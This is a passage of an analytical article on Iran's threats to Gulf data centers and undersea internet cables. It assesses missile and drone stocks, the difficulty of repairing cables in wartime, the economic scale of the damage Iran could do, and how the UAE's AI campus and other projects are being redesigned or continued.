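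The two estimates are compatible, and under either one Iran could repeat its spring bombardment of the UAE, at least in ballistic missiles. At the current rate, Iran would need about 11 months to replace the 551 that the UAE says it shot down. But Iran would also want missiles for Israel and American bases, so it would have to divide them among data centers and many other targets.

Drones matter more than missiles for data centers because drones did the damage in March, but there is less evidence about them. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst now at King's College London, told Bloomberg that Iran might have thousands of Shahed-type weapons, the long-range attack drones it used in the war. Lamson also called public estimates of the missile arsenal "all over the map", because nobody knows exactly how many missiles Iran started with, fired, lost or has since built. Western officials say Russia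 is also supplying Iran with strike weapons, but they haven't said which types or how many.

It is also unknown how many interceptors the Gulf states have left. RUSI says one purpose of Iran's strikes was to use up their air defense stocks. If those stocks are low, a smaller Iranian arsenal could still do as much damage as the larger one did in the spring.

### Disruption or destruction

Andreas Krieg, a security specialist at King's College London, takes Rezaei's threat seriously. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, reports that he distinguished Iran's ability to cause significant disruption from an ability "to systematically destroy the Gulf's digital infrastructure". Krieg also pointed out that a facility can stop working even if its servers survive.

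The war so far supports this distinction. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had 11 working cloud regions in the Gulf before it began. Iran is known to have put only two of them out of reliable service, both Amazon's, although it fired thousands of weapons at the region. Perhaps Iran did not try very hard, and a campaign that made data centers a priority would do more damage. But Iran would have to hit many large sites in several countries, and keep hitting them as they were repaired, while the United States and possibly Israel bombed its launchers.

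For customers, disruption can be bad enough, as those who lost data in Bahrain and the UAE found.

### The threat as deterrence

Many analysts think Iran mainly wants to prevent an attack. AL-MONITOR's *From Hormuz to data centers* (2026), an analysis by a correspondent in Tehran, describes the warnings as an attempt to turn Iran's vulnerability to bombing into leverage. It calls this a gamble, since Tehran has to convince its enemies that a new war would do them too much harm, without provoking that war. RUSI similarly links the March strikes to an effort to restore deterrence by harming America's Gulf allies.

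Iran has good reason to threaten an AI campus without destroying it, because the threat puts pressure on Emirati officials and American investors only while they still have something to lose. Stephen N R argues that bombing the campus would also widen the war, damage Iran's relations with its neighbors and bring more international pressure. Iran would lose the most by bombing a campus in the UAE, which has taken a more conciliatory line toward Tehran.

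The threat is still credible. Iran hit Amazon on the second day of the war without any known warning, and it has to carry out some threats for later ones to be believed. The threat may also be deterring the United States. Stephen N R (2026), in *Has Iran’s surviving missile arsenal changed Trump’s war calculations?*, treats the remaining missiles as a real obstacle to American plans for new strikes. If they are, Washington is probably more worried about missiles hitting American bases and Israeli cities than about attacks on data centers.

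### What losing the Gulf's cables would do

When an undersea cable breaks, network equipment automatically reroutes its traffic over other links. The remaining links have to carry more data, often over longer distances, so they become slow and congested. Experts cited in The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), a Reuters report, expected slower internet, financial and cloud services.

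The effect of cutting the Gulf's internet cables would vary by country. The UAE, Oman and Saudi Arabia all have coasts outside the Strait of Hormuz where other cables can come ashore. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar have no such coasts and would have to rely on land links through their neighbors. Satellites could keep essential communications going but carry far less data than fiber. ynet's *Iran plans to cut Gulf internet cables and block repairs* (2026) describes global exposure as limited and notes that Israel's Mediterranean cables avoid Hormuz.

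Cutting cables would do little to the data centers. A cloud region's zones communicate over land, so a bank in Abu Dhabi could still serve local customers from local servers. An AI campus could keep training a model but might struggle to sell its computing power abroad. The worst case is an attack on both cables and data centers, because customers need working international links to move their data out.

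The Red Sea is far more important to the rest of the world. According to the Al Jazeera article, the research firm TeleGeography estimates that cables there carry more than 90% of the data capacity between Europe and Asia. Nearly a fifth of global internet traffic passes through Bab al-Mandeb, the strait at the sea's southern end. In September the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, captured territory along that coast. If the Red Sea cables were damaged, cables around Africa and across the Pacific could carry some of the traffic, with longer delays, but not all of it. Rezaei's and Javani's warnings did not include this danger, which would come from a wider war.

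### Why repairs would be slow

In peacetime, a specialized ship repairs a broken undersea cable by lifting the two ends to the surface and joining in a new piece. The work itself can take only days. But few such ships exist, and a ship has to stay almost still during the repair, which makes it an easy target.

A war adds several delays to repairs. The owners need permits from the countries whose waters they enter and guarantees that nobody will fire on the crew. Insurers may refuse to cover the voyage. In the Strait of Hormuz, somebody might also have to clear mines first. After a drifting ship apparently cut three Red Sea cables with its anchor in February 2024, during the Houthi campaign against shipping, repairs took months. The Iranian officials told Reuters they planned to prevent repairs, which no opponent was set on doing in the Red Sea case. ynet also reports that outages in the Gulf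 could last months.

### Could Iran cause a crisis worse than 1929?

Rezaei's prediction is far off if it is based on the value of what Iran could destroy. The table compares several values with that of the American stock market, which was worth more than $60 trillion at the end of 2025.

| What Iran might destroy | Value | Share of a $60 trillion market |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in Amazon's and Microsoft's main prewar Gulf plans | About $25 billion | 0.04% |
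| Stargate UAE, complete | $30 billion | 0.05% |
| The entire 5-gigawatt UAE campus, at $50 billion per gigawatt | $250 billion | 0.4% |
| Iranian state television's estimate of America's "digital footprint" | $2 trillion | 3% |

These percentages show only scale, since a company's shares are not worth the same as its buildings. They also overstate the companies' potential losses in Rezaei's favor, because most of the UAE campus has not been built yet and Emirati owners would bear part of any loss.

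The last row uses Press TV's doubtful number unadjusted. That number may come from President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, which produced more than $2 trillion in investment pledges, according to Responsible Statecraft. Those pledges covered many industries and included large promises by Gulf states to spend in the United States, so their total does not measure the value of American data centers in the Gulf.

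Investment in the Gulf also looks small compared with what American companies spend overall. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, much of it for data centers. The first two rows of the table total $55 billion, less than two months of that spending, and the companies had planned to spread it over years. Amazon's planned investment for 2026 would pay for Stargate UAE seven times.

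The Gulf clearly has only a minor share of American companies' computing capacity, though there is no reliable figure for it. Amazon said in October 2025 that AWS had added more than 3.8 gigawatts of power capacity in a year. The first part of Stargate UAE, at 200 megawatts, is about a twentieth of that. Stephen N R cites an International Energy Agency forecast that the United States will have around half of the global data center market by 2030. OpenAI, the best-known company involved in Stargate UAE, will also have very large sites in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that one of them will have computing power equal to about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028.

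Rezaei's argument therefore depends on an enormous panic among investors. A 10% fall in American shares would wipe out $6 trillion, 200 times the cost of Stargate UAE. Between 1929 and 1932 the Dow Jones index lost almost 90% of its value.

The damage to two of AWS's cloud regions was also a partial test, and AWS as a whole kept growing fast. An attack on a famous AI campus might frighten investors more, but there is no obvious reason it would frighten them hundreds of times more.

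### Oil, insurance and confidence

A new war could do serious economic harm apart from the loss of data centers, mainly through oil. Closing the Strait of Hormuz raises the price of fuel and transport for almost everyone, including people who own no shares. Stephen N R accepts that a regional war disrupting energy, trade and investment at the same time could have serious economic consequences, but considers the claim of a crisis worse than 1929 unsubstantiated. If a recession did follow such a war, the loss of data centers would probably have contributed very little to it.

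Over time, attacks also make war-risk insurance more expensive or harder to get. Owners need this separate cover because ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage. Insurers and data center companies seldom publish their terms, and it is unclear how far prices have risen since March or who bore Amazon's losses. If, hypothetically, cover for a $30 billion campus cost an extra 1% of the campus's value each year, the owners would pay $300 million more. An increase of that size could change where a company builds, but it would not cause a stock market crash.

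Confidence in American AI companies may be most vulnerable because of their reliance on Gulf money. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report in a Saudi newspaper, says that state-backed Gulf investors are among the main backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. In July the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals, well over the cost of Stargate UAE. A long war could force Gulf governments to spend more on defense and reconstruction and less on American AI companies. Such a cut would hurt the industry more than the loss of one campus, but it would not amount to another Great Depression.

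### Protecting the buildings

The largest known change is to the UAE's planned 5-gigawatt campus, which was going to occupy 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. In September, The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report, cited six anonymous sources who said the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. They said Emirati officials had begun reviewing their plans soon after Iran started firing at the Gulf.

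According to these sources, officials were adding missile and drone interceptors and electronic jamming to the design. They were also considering blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, and some underground construction. The most sensitive data, such as military data, might be stored inside mountains. The UAE is considering similar protection for other projects. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that Dubai's planned new airport may also be partly underground.

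Spreading out the campus would limit what one attack could destroy. But each site would need its own defenses, power supply and fiber links, and training a large AI model is easier when the chips are close together. Power is a particular problem because the whole project could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect costs or schedules, or how close the government was to a final plan.

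G42 neither confirmed nor denied the redesign to Reuters, saying that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under "continuous review" for security. Putting military data inside a mountain would also have a legal benefit, because it would separate that data from civilian customers.

It is less clear what companies are doing to protect existing cloud regions. Owners cannot easily move a finished data center underground, so they have to rely on national air defenses, stronger structures around it and copies of the data elsewhere.

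### Keeping copies abroad

Moving data abroad, as AWS advised in March, is the cheapest protection for most customers. RUSI writes that the strikes cast doubt on the idea that a country is safest when its data is stored within its borders. Foreign data centers helped Ukraine keep expanding its digital public services under Russian attack. Estonia keeps government data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg that remains under Estonian control.

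Rules on where data must stay can prevent governments from copying it abroad. RUSI warns that most governments also don't know in enough detail which of their essential services depend on which data centers, so they may not know what to copy. It adds that relying on American companies may itself be a risk if an enemy treats their buildings as targets. Keeping a copy in Frankfurt or Ohio greatly reduces that risk, but it doesn't help customers who lose their connection to the copy.

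### Which projects have continued

Most of the large projects have continued, at least according to the companies building them.

| Project | Latest known state |
|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | Under construction, with added protection; due to start operating by the end of 2026 |
| The rest of the UAE campus | Probably moving to several sites; no final plan announced |
| Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company | Planning more than 6 gigawatts and seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors |
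| Amazon in Saudi Arabia | Up to 50 megawatts for an AI zone by 2028 |
| Microsoft's Saudi cloud region | Scheduled in September to open to customers in November 2026 |

Work on the UAE campus continued after the companies took measures to protect their workers at the height of the war, Al-Eqtisadiah reports. Khazna, which is building the campus, said in September that it had seen no fall in customer demand or confidence. Khazna has an interest in saying so, but the schedule for the first 200 megawatts had not slipped by late October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The US government has helped by letting G42 and certain other companies buy advanced AI chips without seeking approval each time.

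OpenAI has scaled back plans for other Stargate sites outside the United States, and the UAE campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. Neither change is known to be a response to the war. In early November, three weeks after Rezaei's first threat, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that the company had signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi. Gulf funds were also discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

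### Should the build-out slow down?

Foreign companies have the strongest case for caution. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Western cloud companies would probably spread their data centers differently around the world as a hedge. He said Gulf funds could pay for buildings and electricity, but without long-term commitments from those companies the projects could end up as expensive real estate with no servers. An adviser to data center operators at FTI Capital Advisors said some international investors were going ahead almost as before, while others preferred to wait. Muhammad Saad writes in Responsible Statecraft that the ceasefire did not resolve the sites' alleged military role, leaving Iran a reason to attack them.

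Some argue that the build-out is still sound because its original attractions have survived the war. RUSI lists cheap energy, wealthy Gulf state funds and a location between Europe and Asia. Global Times cites Newsweek's argument that Gulf sites also help Washington compete with China while avoiding Americans' opposition to data centers near their homes. Krieg expects the threat to change the cost and location of AI investment, but not to reverse the Gulf's ambitions. He also says the war has damaged the region's reputation for stability.

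Krieg's view fits the evidence best. How much risk is acceptable also depends on what a data center is used for. The owners of a campus that trains AI models can reasonably decide how much risk to accept, because losing a few months' work there wouldn't stop anyone's wages. A cloud region that runs banks and government services exposes people who had no say in the decision, so the case for slowing down until customers have working copies abroad is much stronger.

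In October, MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) found that almost all of the Gulf's planned data centers were still at the design stage, when moving a site or strengthening a building costs much less than after construction.
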